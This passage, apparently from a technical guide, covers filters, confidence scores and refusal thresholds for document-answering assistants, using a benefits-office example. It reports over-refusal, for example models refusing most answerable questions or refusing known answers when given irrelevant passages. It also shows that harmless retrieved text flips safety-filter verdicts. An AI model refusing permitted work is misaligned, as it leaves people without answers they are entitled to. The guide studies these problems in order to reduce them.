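They then had a strong language model check each drafted answer against a statement of what the recipient was entitled to know. The model could leave the draft alone, delete words, or substitute a refusal if nothing useful would remain. Of the 5,184 answers from the six systems, the number that gave away the whole secret fell from 546 to 5. On the 204 tasks judged by the content of the answer, refusals rose from 10.4% to 13.3%.

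This is strong evidence for checking the answer, but the checking model was given a specific statement of permitted information for every task. An operator would have to write something similar for each type of enquiry. The model did not need to be given the secrets themselves, so the operator would not have to keep a list of them.

| What the filter examines | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
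|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Requests on a forbidden subject | Sensitive answers to harmless questions | False flags on alarming words |
| Source documents | Known facts in recognisable passages | Facts that emerge from a combination | Lost context, and an extra model call if done for each question |
| Drafted answer | Sensitive content, whatever the question | Hints and wordings it fails to recognise | The user waits for both a draft and a check |

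For the fraud limit, the office could reasonably use all three. It could delete the sentence, divert questions about the limit so that claimants get a clear explanation, and check drafts in case another document mentions the figure.

### Verdicts that change with retrieved text

A filter can judge a question alone or together with the retrieved passages. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding passages changes the verdict. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from retrieved documents.) The study used five filters: three versions of Llama Guard and two GPT-oss models adapted for the study. Each filter judged a question alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages did not change what the user was asking, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

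Adding the passages changed the filter's verdict on an average of 10.9% of 6,795 harmful questions, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. It also changed the verdict on about 14% of 1,569 safe questions, but only a third of those changes were from right to wrong. The researchers suggest that encyclopaedic text makes a filter more likely to judge a question safe. This corrects some false flags on safe questions but makes the filter miss some harmful ones. An operator who looked only at complaints about wrongful refusals might conclude that the passages had improved the filter.

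When the filters judged answers to the harmful questions, adding the passages changed 8.4% of verdicts. The researchers labelled 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse. GPT-oss-20B was the second most consistent of the five filters on harmful questions but the least consistent on answers to them, so an operator has to test a filter separately on questions and on answers.

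Simple remedies helped little. A single passage was enough to cause many of the changes. Telling the filters to ignore the passages reduced the number of changes in most cases, but for four of the five question filters, a larger share of the changes were for the worse. Letting the larger GPT-oss model reason longer reduced changes by about half a percentage point on questions and 1.5 points on answers.

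The practical response is to run the question filter on the question alone, before retrieval, and to give the answer check the question and the draft without the passages. She et al. studied filters for generally harmful content, and a filter for an operator's own categories might be more or less stable. The operator can easily check this by running the filter on a few hundred questions with and without the passages and counting how many verdicts change, which requires no labels.

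### An early experiment in keeping secrets

Before most of this work appeared, *Secret-Keeping in Question Answering* (Rollings, O'Sullivan and Kulshrestha, 2023) compared checking the answer with removing sensitive information from the source. The paper observed that researchers had studied whether a system could answer a question but had neglected whether it should.

Their check uses two question-answering models. One answers from all the documents, and the other, which they call the secret keeper, answers the same question from a store that contains only secrets. The system converts both answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and computes their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction. If the similarity exceeds 0.5, the system assumes the first answer reveals a secret and blocks it.

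At the benefits office, the store would contain the sentence about the fraud limit. If a claimant asked for the limit, both models would return the same sum and the system would block it. If she asked for her renewal date, the secret keeper would find nothing relevant and return an unrelated phrase. The system would then normally give her the date.

For the alternative design, the researchers compared every sentence in the documents with every secret and deleted the close matches before taking any questions. They took questions and passages from SQuAD, a standard reading test for machines, and designated up to 32 passages as secret. They varied the share of the secret text in the store, from a quarter to all of it, and the share of questions about secrets. In total, they ran 325 experiments with more than 190,000 attempted questions. The table gives the averages.

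| Design | Model | Accuracy | False refusals | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | RoBERTa | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| No protection | DistilBERT | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Check on the answer | RoBERTa | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Check on the answer | DistilBERT | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Check on the answer | Custom | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Secrets removed from the source | RoBERTa | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

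Rollings and colleagues define leakage as the proportion of answers containing secrets that the secret keeper fails to identify. By that definition, a system with no secret keeper should have a leakage of 1.00, but the table gives 0.43. The denominator must therefore be all the questions, including those that had nothing to do with secrets. Both unprotected models have the same figure although one is more accurate, which fits this reading. Presumably about 43% of the questions concerned secrets, and the unprotected systems revealed all of those secrets.

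On that reading, the check with RoBERTa leaked 25 of every 43 secrets, or 58%, and removal leaked 26 of 43, or 60%. If the false refusal rate of 0.03 is also a share of all questions, it amounts to about 5% of the ordinary ones.

Accuracy falls from 0.91 to 0.65 mostly because a blocked secret counts as a question not answered correctly. About 18 of the 26 points lost come from secrets that the system was right to withhold.

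The denominator also affects one of the paper's main conclusions. Rollings and colleagues report that leakage rises steeply as the proportion of questions about secrets increases, which they attribute to interrogation. But if leakage is measured as a share of all questions and the filter misses a constant 58% of secrets, leakage will rise with that proportion even though the filter performs no worse. The experiment drew its questions at random and did not simulate a user who learns from each refusal, so it provides little evidence about real interrogation.

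Two other findings are better supported. The check leaked much more when its store of secrets held only a quarter of the text. The rate of false refusals also rose from 0.01 to 0.04 as the number of secret passages grew to 32.

Individual failures show why a similarity score is a crude test. When asked which mountain has snow all year round, the main model gave the secret answer, Mount Kenya. The secret keeper found another correct answer in its store, Mount Wilson, so the answers did not match and the system released the secret. When asked how many weight rooms an athletic centre has, the main model answered "three". The secret keeper, using a text about chemistry, answered "two", and the system blocked a harmless reply because number words have similar embeddings. That fault would be serious at the benefits office, where many answers are sums and dates.

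Removal took up to 16 times as long as the answer checks when there were many secrets, and it could delete text that the model needed for a permitted answer. It never refused an ordinary question, but that result doesn't account for ordinary questions it answered wrongly because it had deleted the relevant passage. The answer check, however, requires the operator to keep all its secrets in one unencrypted file, which is an obvious target for a thief.

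The models in this experiment copied short phrases out of passages. Current systems write whole paragraphs, and a single similarity score for a paragraph could easily miss a secret that is only four words long. A language model that reads the draft, as in the 2026 study of assistants with memory, is now the better choice, though testing an answer against known secrets is still useful for exact figures.

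### The filter's threshold and the number of sensitive questions

Most filters give each question a score, and the operator chooses the score at which a question counts as sensitive. Lowering this threshold catches more of the sensitive questions but also flags more of the ordinary ones. This threshold is separate from the confidence threshold.

Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 questions, of which 100 are sensitive. If the filter catches 90% of the sensitive questions and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary ones, it routes away 90 sensitive questions and 45 of the 900 ordinary ones, and lets 10 sensitive questions through. A third of the 135 questions it routes away are therefore ordinary, even though it flags only 5% of ordinary questions.

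The proportion depends on how common sensitive questions are, which statisticians call the base rate. With the same filter and 1,000 questions:

| Sensitive questions | Caught | Missed | Ordinary questions flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | about 50 | 85% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 33% |
| 400 | 360 | 40 | 30 | 8% |

Test sets tend to resemble the bottom row. About 43% of the questions in the secret-keeping experiment apparently concerned secrets, and 61% of Chen's test prompts were violations. If a filter seems precise in such a test but is used in a service where one question in a hundred is sensitive, most of the people it turns away may be innocent. An operator can estimate this by applying two rates from the test, the share of sensitive questions caught and the share of ordinary ones flagged, to its own mix of questions.

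A small reduction in the false-flag rate can therefore matter more than a large improvement in detection. If the office with 100 sensitive questions cut its rate from 5% to 0.5%, it would wrongly turn away about 5 people instead of 45. Chen's trained model reached a similar rate, 0.42%, on legal questions.

Raising the threshold flags fewer ordinary questions but misses more sensitive ones. In an invented example, a low threshold might catch 97 of 100 sensitive questions but flag 108 ordinary ones, while a higher threshold might flag only 9 ordinary questions but miss 25 sensitive ones. Xu and colleagues tried several thresholds on two sets of conversations, one about sensitive topics and one of everyday small talk, to find values that caught enough of the first set without flagging too much of the second. They chose 0.55 for most topics and 0.7 for sexual content.

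Even with this tuning, the topic filter made the chatbot change the subject in 8.0% of its replies during ordinary conversation, compared with 2.6% for the researchers' standard filter for offensive language. When people compared conversations, 63% preferred the chatbot with no filter to the one with the topic filter. The researchers decided they would rather deploy the filter for offensive language.

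The office can set different thresholds for different categories. The threshold for fraud limits should be low, because a leaked limit does lasting damage, while a claimant who gets the fixed reply by mistake can telephone. The threshold for party politics can also be low, because a flagged question still goes to the answering model and a false flag barely affects the user. The threshold should be highest where flagged questions are refused outright and the information would be harmless if it got out. Since users experience every refusal alike, the office also has to consider these thresholds alongside the confidence threshold.

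In the filter's log, harmless questions that were wrongly flagged are easier to find than sensitive questions that got through. Anyone who reads the 135 flagged questions will find the 45 harmless ones, but the 10 sensitive questions that the filter missed are among the 865 that passed, and a random sample of 100 of those would contain about one.

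## Measuring how confident the system is

After a question passes the filter and the model drafts an answer, the system has to estimate how likely the draft is to be right. Suppose a claimant asks the benefits assistant "How long do I have to appeal?" and the draft reads "You have 28 days". The manual gives 28 days for an appeal, but it also gives 14 days for an informal review and two months for appeals about a different benefit. The scores below are invented, but engineers use all the methods.

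### Ways to score one answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability based on everything before it. Suppose the four tokens of the draft had probabilities of 0.90 ("You"), 0.95 ("have"), 0.70 ("28") and 0.98 ("days"). Multiplying them gives 0.59, the probability of the whole sentence. The product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so an answer of forty tokens at 0.97 each would score only 0.30. Engineers therefore often take the geometric mean, which for L tokens is the product raised to the power 1/L. Here it is 0.88, well above the 0.70 probability of "28", the only token the claimant cares about. In a long answer, one unusual but harmless word can also lower the score, as Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*.

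The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the score takes almost no extra computation. However, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial services often restrict access to the probabilities.

One method that works with any model is to ask for its confidence as a percentage along with the answer. The prompt in that study specifies a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 means complete certainty and 50 means a coin flip. This adds only a few tokens, but the number may partly depend on the prompt's wording.

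The system can also show the model its own draft and ask whether it is correct, allowing only "True" or "False" as a reply. It then reads the probabilities of those two words. If "True" has a probability of 0.72 and "False" 0.18, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18), or 0.80. Researchers call this P(True) or self-verification. It needs one more short call to the model and the probabilities for a single token.

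Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and see whether the answers agree. Five samples might look like this:

| Sample | Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You have 28 days. | 28 days |
| 2 | Four weeks. | 28 days |
| 3 | 14 days. | 14 days |
| 4 | The limit is 28 days. | 28 days |
| 5 | You have two months. | Two months |

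The simplest score is the share of samples that match the most common answer, here 3 in 5, or 0.60. A program that compared exact wording would find five different answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) avoid this by grouping samples by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model or a specialised classifier can check.

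*Semantic entropy* measures how widely the samples spread over these groups. If p is the share of samples in a group, the entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all groups. Here the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which contribute 0.31, 0.32 and 0.32, for a total of 0.95. The entropy would be 0 if all five samples agreed and ln 5, or 1.61, if they all differed. Entropy falls as confidence rises, so the office could use 1 − 0.95/1.61, or 0.41, as the confidence score.

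Entropy can change even when agreement does not. If the samples had split three to two, agreement would still be 0.60, but entropy would be only 0.67 because there are fewer rival answers. By a third measure, the gap between the two most common answers, the three-to-two split would be less certain, since the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2.

Grouping can go wrong, as in one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, where the method separated answers that gave a full date from one that gave only the year, and so wrongly indicated uncertainty. Long answers need more work because two paragraphs may match on one fact and differ on another. For these, the researchers split the text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question.

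Sampling doesn't require access to the model's internals if the system only counts answers, as above, but the standard version of semantic entropy also uses token probabilities. The main drawback of sampling is the extra computation. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples per question, and other researchers have used 16.

A *trained probe* is a small classifier that uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text, to predict whether an answer is right. The office would need a few thousand past answers that staff had marked right or wrong. It would record the activations for each answer and train the probe to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For the appeal draft, the probe might return 0.66. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide, and the office would have to retrain the probe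 whenever it replaced the model.

Finally, an assistant that searches documents already has a retrieval score, usually the similarity between the embedding of the question and that of each passage. The closest passage might score 0.91, which shows that it is about appeals, but not that it covers the right benefit or that the model read it correctly. Huang and colleagues give the example of a question about the payment deadline for a type of bank card, which may retrieve similar documents about different subtypes. Their system's search ranked the right document first only about 54% of the time, and in the top ten about 84% of the time.

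| Score | Value for the draft | Extra cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.59, or 0.88 as a mean | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| Stated percentage | 0.90 | A few tokens | Any model |
| True-or-false check | 0.80 | One short call | Probabilities for one token |
| Agreement | 0.60 | Several more answers | Any model |
| Semantic entropy | 0.41 after conversion | Several more answers, plus comparisons of meaning | Any model, if counting answers |
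| Trained probe | 0.66 | Labelled answers and extra computation | Internal activations |
| Retrieval similarity | 0.91 | None | Search results only |

### Calibration and ranking

If the threshold were 0.80, the office's choice of score would determine whether the assistant gave this draft or withheld it. A threshold can work even when the scores are far from the true probabilities, as long as answers that are more likely to be correct get higher scores. The table shows two invented scores for each of five drafts.

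| Draft | Outcome | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Right | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Right | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Score A is badly calibrated, because it averages 0.96 when only three of the five drafts (60%) are right. But it ranks the right drafts above the wrong ones, so a threshold of 0.95 would pass all three and stop the two wrong ones. Score B is perfectly calibrated, because it gives every draft 0.60 and 60% of them are right, but with identical scores no threshold can separate the right drafts from the wrong ones.

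Researchers measure how well a confidence score ranks answers with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Score A gets 1, the maximum, and score B gets 0.5, no better than random scores.

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It groups answers into bands by score and averages the gap between average score and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers. Score A has an ECE of 0.36, and score B has an ECE of 0.

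The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It reflects both properties, and lower is better. Score A gets 0.35 and score B gets 0.24, so an operator who compared only Brier scores would choose B, even though B is useless for deciding what to refuse.

A threshold always needs a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones. Whether the score must also be calibrated depends on how the operator sets the threshold. If the office has a set of answers that staff have checked, it can use them to find the 0.95 cut-off for score A. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) also sets a threshold from checked answers. If the office has no such set and chooses 0.80 because it wants every answer to be at least 80% likely to be right, score A will let all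 five drafts through. Calibration also matters if the office shows the score to claimants, compares scores from two different models, or weighs the chance of an error against the harm it would do.

Calibration is easier to fix than ranking. The operator can use checked answers to fit a curve that converts each raw score into the accuracy observed at that score. But a curve that keeps the scores in order cannot improve their ranking, which is why *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) describes calibration as the fixable part and ranking as the hard part. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that if the system answers the same share of questions before and after such a correction, it answers exactly the same questions.

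Temperature scaling is a common correction that softens or sharpens a model's probabilities. In tests on image classifiers, it greatly improved calibration but barely changed how well the classifiers chose what to refuse. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks helped most, because it changed the order of the confidence scores.

Some corrections damage the ranking. Histogram binning replaces every score in a band with the band's average accuracy. If all five drafts fell in one band, binning would change every value of score A to 0.60, making it identical to score B.

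In the month described earlier, the model's drafts would have been right for 810 of the benefits office's 900 ordinary questions. A system that ranked those drafts perfectly and made no filter errors could have given all 810 right answers and no wrong ones, instead of 710 right and 30 wrong.

A score can also be calibrated on average but not for each subject. Suppose that answers scoring 0.90 are right 98% of the time on renewal dates and 66% of the time on work abroad, and that there are three times as many questions about renewal dates. Overall, 90% of the answers are right, so the score looks well calibrated, but a seasonal worker who asks about work abroad has about a one-in-three chance of getting a wrong answer. The office should therefore check calibration separately for its main subjects.

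### Tests of stated percentages

ConfidenceBench, a test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, measures how closely stated confidence percentages match how often the answers are right. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four groups: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, specific words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered every question three times. One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

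The last column below, which is not from the study, gives the Brier score each participant would get by stating its own overall accuracy every time. This score equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy). The difference between it and the actual Brier score shows how much the individual percentages helped.

| Participant | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with a constant percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
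| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but more of Gemini's score comes from answering more questions correctly. The volunteer's percentages were the most informative in the table. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's percentages added nothing, and Flash-Lite's were worse than none. Flash-Lite's percentages were mostly near 25 or between 80 and 100, and had little connection with whether the answer was right.

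The researchers report that five of the fifteen models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected Brier score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence. This result is less bad than it sounds, because a random guesser gets a low Brier score partly by being so predictably wrong. Given their own accuracy, three of the five models scored about as well as they would have by always stating the same percentage, or better. A fourth, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only slightly worse.

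Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company and generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones. An operator therefore has to test the exact model it plans to use, and retest after an upgrade. The test questions are also very different from those at a benefits office, where the model has documents to read and no list of four options.

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested models that did have a document to read. They started with 100 questions that all their leading models could answer from a Wikipedia passage. They then used language models to alter the question or the passage to introduce a flaw, such as a contradiction, a missing fact or a false assumption. Mild changes left the question answerable, while moderate and severe ones called for a refusal. This produced 1,600 test cases. Each model had to answer or refuse,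 give the reason for any refusal, and rate its confidence on a five-level scale.

Claude 4 Sonnet was the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.286. When it chose the highest confidence level, 90–100%, which the researchers count as 95%, it was right 68.5% of the time. GPT-4.1, the worst calibrated, was right 40.6% of the time at that level. These percentages cover both answers and refusals, and a refusal for the wrong reason counts as an error, so they don't show how often a user would have received a wrong answer. But calibration was worse on answers alone, where ECE ranged from 0.406 to 0.580 across the models.

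The models also assigned the highest level to between 73% and 99% of their responses. A threshold cannot separate good responses from bad ones when so many share the top score. A scale of 0 to 100 may help, though a model can still return 95 nearly every time.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. The best models on ConfidenceBench are newer and have much lower ECEs, but the two tests are too different to show how much of that is progress. RefusalBench was designed to find questions that models would misjudge, so the figures should be better for a typical month of questions at the benefits office.

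### Self-checks and repeated samples

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared the true-or-false check with token probabilities on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (difficult science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that target common misconceptions). For the token scores, the study summed or averaged the log-probabilities of each option's tokens, converted the results into shares that sum to 1 across the options, and used the chosen option's share as its confidence score. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

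| Model and test | Average token score | Total token score | True-or-false check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Qwen 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen 1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 |
| Qwen 1.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

On ARC-Challenge, the check made a large difference for both Qwen models. With errors limited to 10% of its answers, Qwen 7B could answer 46% of the questions using the check, 33% using the total token score and under 1% using the average. On TruthfulQA, the check ranked answers less well than the total token score, which needs no second call. TinyLlama's result is below 0.5, so it tended to give its wrong answers higher scores than its right ones.

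Phalod suggests that a model may detect weak reasoning but not a fluent falsehood. The results don't establish this, because the two tests differ in other ways too, but it is plausible, since a model that has learned a misconception will probably apply it again when checking. The wording of the check also mattered, as changing its opening sentence raised Qwen 1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

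For Qwen 7B on ARC-Challenge, the check improved ranking, raising AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886, but worsened calibration, raising ECE from 0.166 to 0.239. An operator could use the resulting score with a threshold set from answers checked for correctness, but should not present it to users as a probability.

All the models in this study are small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Farquhar and colleagues, who tested models of up to 70 billion, found that P(True) seemed to improve with size. Even so, semantic entropy did better, with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task in which the models answered without documents. P(True) scored 0.698, entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning 0.691, and a trained probe 0.687. Their models were versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, all now old, so the differences between methods may not hold for current models.

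Semantic entropy detects what the researchers call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, but not errors that the model makes every time. If the manual still gave last year's appeal deadline, all five samples would probably repeat it, and the entropy would be 0. More samples would not help, so the office would need to keep its documents up to date and have staff check some of the high-confidence answers.

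### A probe in a bank's support system

Huang and colleagues tested a probe at Capital One, a US bank, in a system that support staff use to find answers in about 8,500 internal documents. The system passes the question, the retrieved text and the drafted answer through Llama 3.1 8B a second time and records the activations from one layer at each token of the answer. A small network reads these activations in sequence and produces a score from 0 to 1. To train the network, the researchers sampled answers that staff had rated thumbs up or down, then asked experts to judge whether each was correct, complete and supported by the documents.

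The probe's AUROC was 0.772, compared with 0.663 for a score based on token probabilities. A tool that checks whether the documents support the answer had an AUROC of 0.634 after the researchers adapted it to the bank's data. Without any refusals, 90% of the system's answers were right. Withholding the 29.9% of answers that scored below 0.5 raised this to 95%.

That halved the error rate, but the system withheld about 30 of every 100 drafts, and by the study's figures roughly 24 of those were right. The bank may find this worthwhile because its staff can look up the answers themselves, but a claimant who gets no answer from the benefits assistant at midnight may have nobody to ask until morning.

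This score is also not a probability. About 14% of the drafts scored below 0.1, yet around two thirds of those were right. An office that read the score as a probability would discard these drafts believing that nearly all of them were wrong. The score still ranked answers better than the alternatives did, and the bank had labelled data, so it could choose a threshold based on measured results.

Using activations from the middle of the model instead of the final layer gave slightly better results, with 97% of answers right when the system withheld 31.3%. It also cut the average scoring time from 206 to 127 milliseconds in the bank's production software, which is fast enough for a live service. The researchers ruled out repeated sampling as too slow and expensive.

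Nobody outside the bank can check these results, because the data are private. They also come from one small model on one set of documents. Farquhar and colleagues found that their simpler probe did worse on kinds of question it had not been trained on. If the government introduced a new benefit, the office's probe might be least reliable when claimants had the most questions. Developers can also train the answering model itself to judge when to abstain, which raises similar problems.

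### How retrieved documents distort confidence

Retrieved passages can change how a filter classifies a question, and they affect the answering model's confidence even more. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues gave models factual questions with no passages, with ten irrelevant ones, or with one relevant passage among nine irrelevant ones. They chose irrelevant passages that resembled the question in wording and meaning, so many of them would have had high retrieval scores.

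The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers determined which questions the model already knew by having it answer them repeatedly without documents.

| Passages supplied | Questions refused | Known questions refused | Accuracy of given answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 0% | 41.1% |
| Ten irrelevant | 36.3% | 35.5% | 16.8% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0% | 0% | 86.3% |

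When given only irrelevant passages, the model refused more than a third of the questions it could have answered from memory. When it did answer, it was usually wrong, and its confidence scores were too high. No single adjustment to the confidence threshold can fix both problems, because raising it would stop more of the wrong answers but would not recover answers to the questions the model had already refused.

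The researchers measured confidence by agreement among 16 samples and found that one relevant passage was enough to restore calibration. For Llama 3.1 8B on English questions, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.127 without passages, 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones and 0.026 when one of the ten was relevant. Adding ten more irrelevant passages to the set with the relevant one made almost no difference. With a relevant passage, the models tended to be slightly under-confident on most questions, so a strict threshold would withhold some right answers.

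The researchers then tried measuring the model's confidence twice, with and without the passages, and using the change to judge whether the passages had helped. If the model seemed to know the answer by itself, the system could ignore the passages. With ten irrelevant passages and no special training, the system refused 28.2% of the questions whose answers the model knew, down from 77.0% with a single threshold. The share of questions handled correctly, by either a right answer or a proper refusal, rose from 43.7% to 52.3%.

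The benefits office should be wary of copying the whole method, because a model's memory of benefit rules may be years out of date and the office would not want answers that ignore the manual. It could still compare the model's confidence with and without the passages. If adding them barely changes the confidence, they may not contain the answer, and the assistant could search again before it refuses.

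Both models in this study are small, but larger ones also struggle with flawed documents. In RefusalBench, Claude 4 Sonnet correctly refused 73.0% of the unanswerable questions when it had a single passage, but only 36.1% in a harder version with ten passages per question. The best model on that version correctly refused 47.4%. GPT-4o refused too often on the single-passage test. It answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable questions, but it also refused 62.8% of the answerable ones. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for longer improved its refusals by less than one percentage point.

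A score tested on questions with the right passage attached will therefore look better than it does in use. The office should test its score with the passages its own search returns, and report results separately for questions where the search found the answer and questions where it did not. The appeal question would reveal the problem if the search returned only the pages on informal reviews and the other benefit, and the system drafted "You have 14 days" with a score of 0.90.

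## Setting the confidence threshold

The benefits office has so far used a threshold of 0.80 without giving a reason. An operator can justify a threshold by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of a refusal, or it can set the highest error rate it will accept and look for a threshold that stays within it.

### The cost rule

Suppose a right answer carries no penalty, a wrong answer a penalty of L, and a refusal a penalty of R. If a draft has a chance e of being wrong, giving it incurs an average penalty of e × L, and withholding it incurs R. Answering is therefore the better choice as long as e is at most R/L, so the confidence threshold is 1 − R/L. Chow derived this rule in 1957 for machines that read cheques.

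Suppose staff estimate that a refusal costs a claimant £10 in time and trouble and a wrong answer costs £50 in lost benefit and corrections. R/L is then 0.2, so the assistant should answer when the chance of error is at most 20%, the threshold of 0.80. If a wrong answer cost £200, the threshold would be 0.95. If a refusal did as much harm as an error, the assistant should never refuse. The threshold depends only on the ratio, so the office does not need exact prices.

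Because the rule compares R/L with a probability, it needs calibrated scores or measured error rates. It also assumes that every error does equal harm, so questions where a mistake does more harm, such as those about eviction deadlines, need their own stricter threshold. The harm from a refusal can also depend on the threshold. If every refused claimant phones an adviser, a stricter threshold lengthens the queue, and each refusal then does more harm than the office estimated.

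### Confidence targets in test scores

Examiners use the same rule when they deduct marks for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of language models encourage guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". It proposes stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

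If a model has a chance q of being right, its expected score for answering is q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t), which simplifies to (q − t)/(1 − t). Declining scores zero, so answering has the higher expected score only when q is greater than t. This is Chow's rule in different units. Compared with a right answer, declining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + t/(1 − t), or 1/(1 − t). Dividing the first loss by the second gives R/L = 1 − t.

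| Confidence target | Points lost for a wrong answer | Highest acceptable chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5% |

The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for a confidence target of 0.75, but the formula gives 0.75/0.25, or 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would raise the expected score whenever confidence was above 67%. The later version in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), has the correct figure.

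That version also tests whether models adjust to a stated target. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, with instructions equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores, worse than the zero they would have got by declining every question. A negative score means that more than a quarter of the given answers were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than a tenth at a penalty of 9. Having the model answer twice, and decline if it judged the two answers inconsistent, helped at every penalty above zero.

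Even a model trained to follow such targets may miss them. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to respond to a confidence target in the prompt. Across eight tests, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased refusals from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of the given answers from about 68% to 81%, which is still about nine points short of the 0.9 target. An operator who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" therefore still has to measure how many of the answers are right.

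### An example with four confidence bands

Suppose staff check the assistant's drafts for 1,000 ordinary questions, a harder set than the month described earlier, and group them by confidence score.

| Confidence score | Questions | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.95 | 400 | 392 | 8 | 2% |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 300 | 264 | 36 | 12% |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 200 | 130 | 70 | 35% |
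| Below 0.50 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 70% |

The office can then calculate the effect of each threshold. The last column gives the number of right answers lost for each error avoided, compared with the threshold in the row above.

| Threshold | Questions refused | Wrong answers given | Error rate among answers | Right answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 184 | 18.4% | – |
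| 0.50 | 10% | 114 | 12.7% | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | 30% | 44 | 6.3% | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8 | 2.0% | 7.3 |

The first refusals lose few right answers because most of the withheld drafts are wrong. The last increase in the threshold, from 0.80 to 0.95, removes 36 errors but loses 264 right answers, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth more than 7.3 right answers. The office estimates that a wrong answer costs £40 more than a refusal and that losing a right answer costs £10, so avoiding an error is worth four right answers. The office should therefore stop at 0.80, where errors and refusals together cost £5,200, compared with £6,700 at 0.50 and £6,400 at 0.95. If a wrong answer cost £100, avoiding it would be worth nine right answers, and 0.95 would be the better choice.

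Managers may be able to say whether they would give up seven right answers to prevent one wrong answer, even if they cannot put a price on the error.

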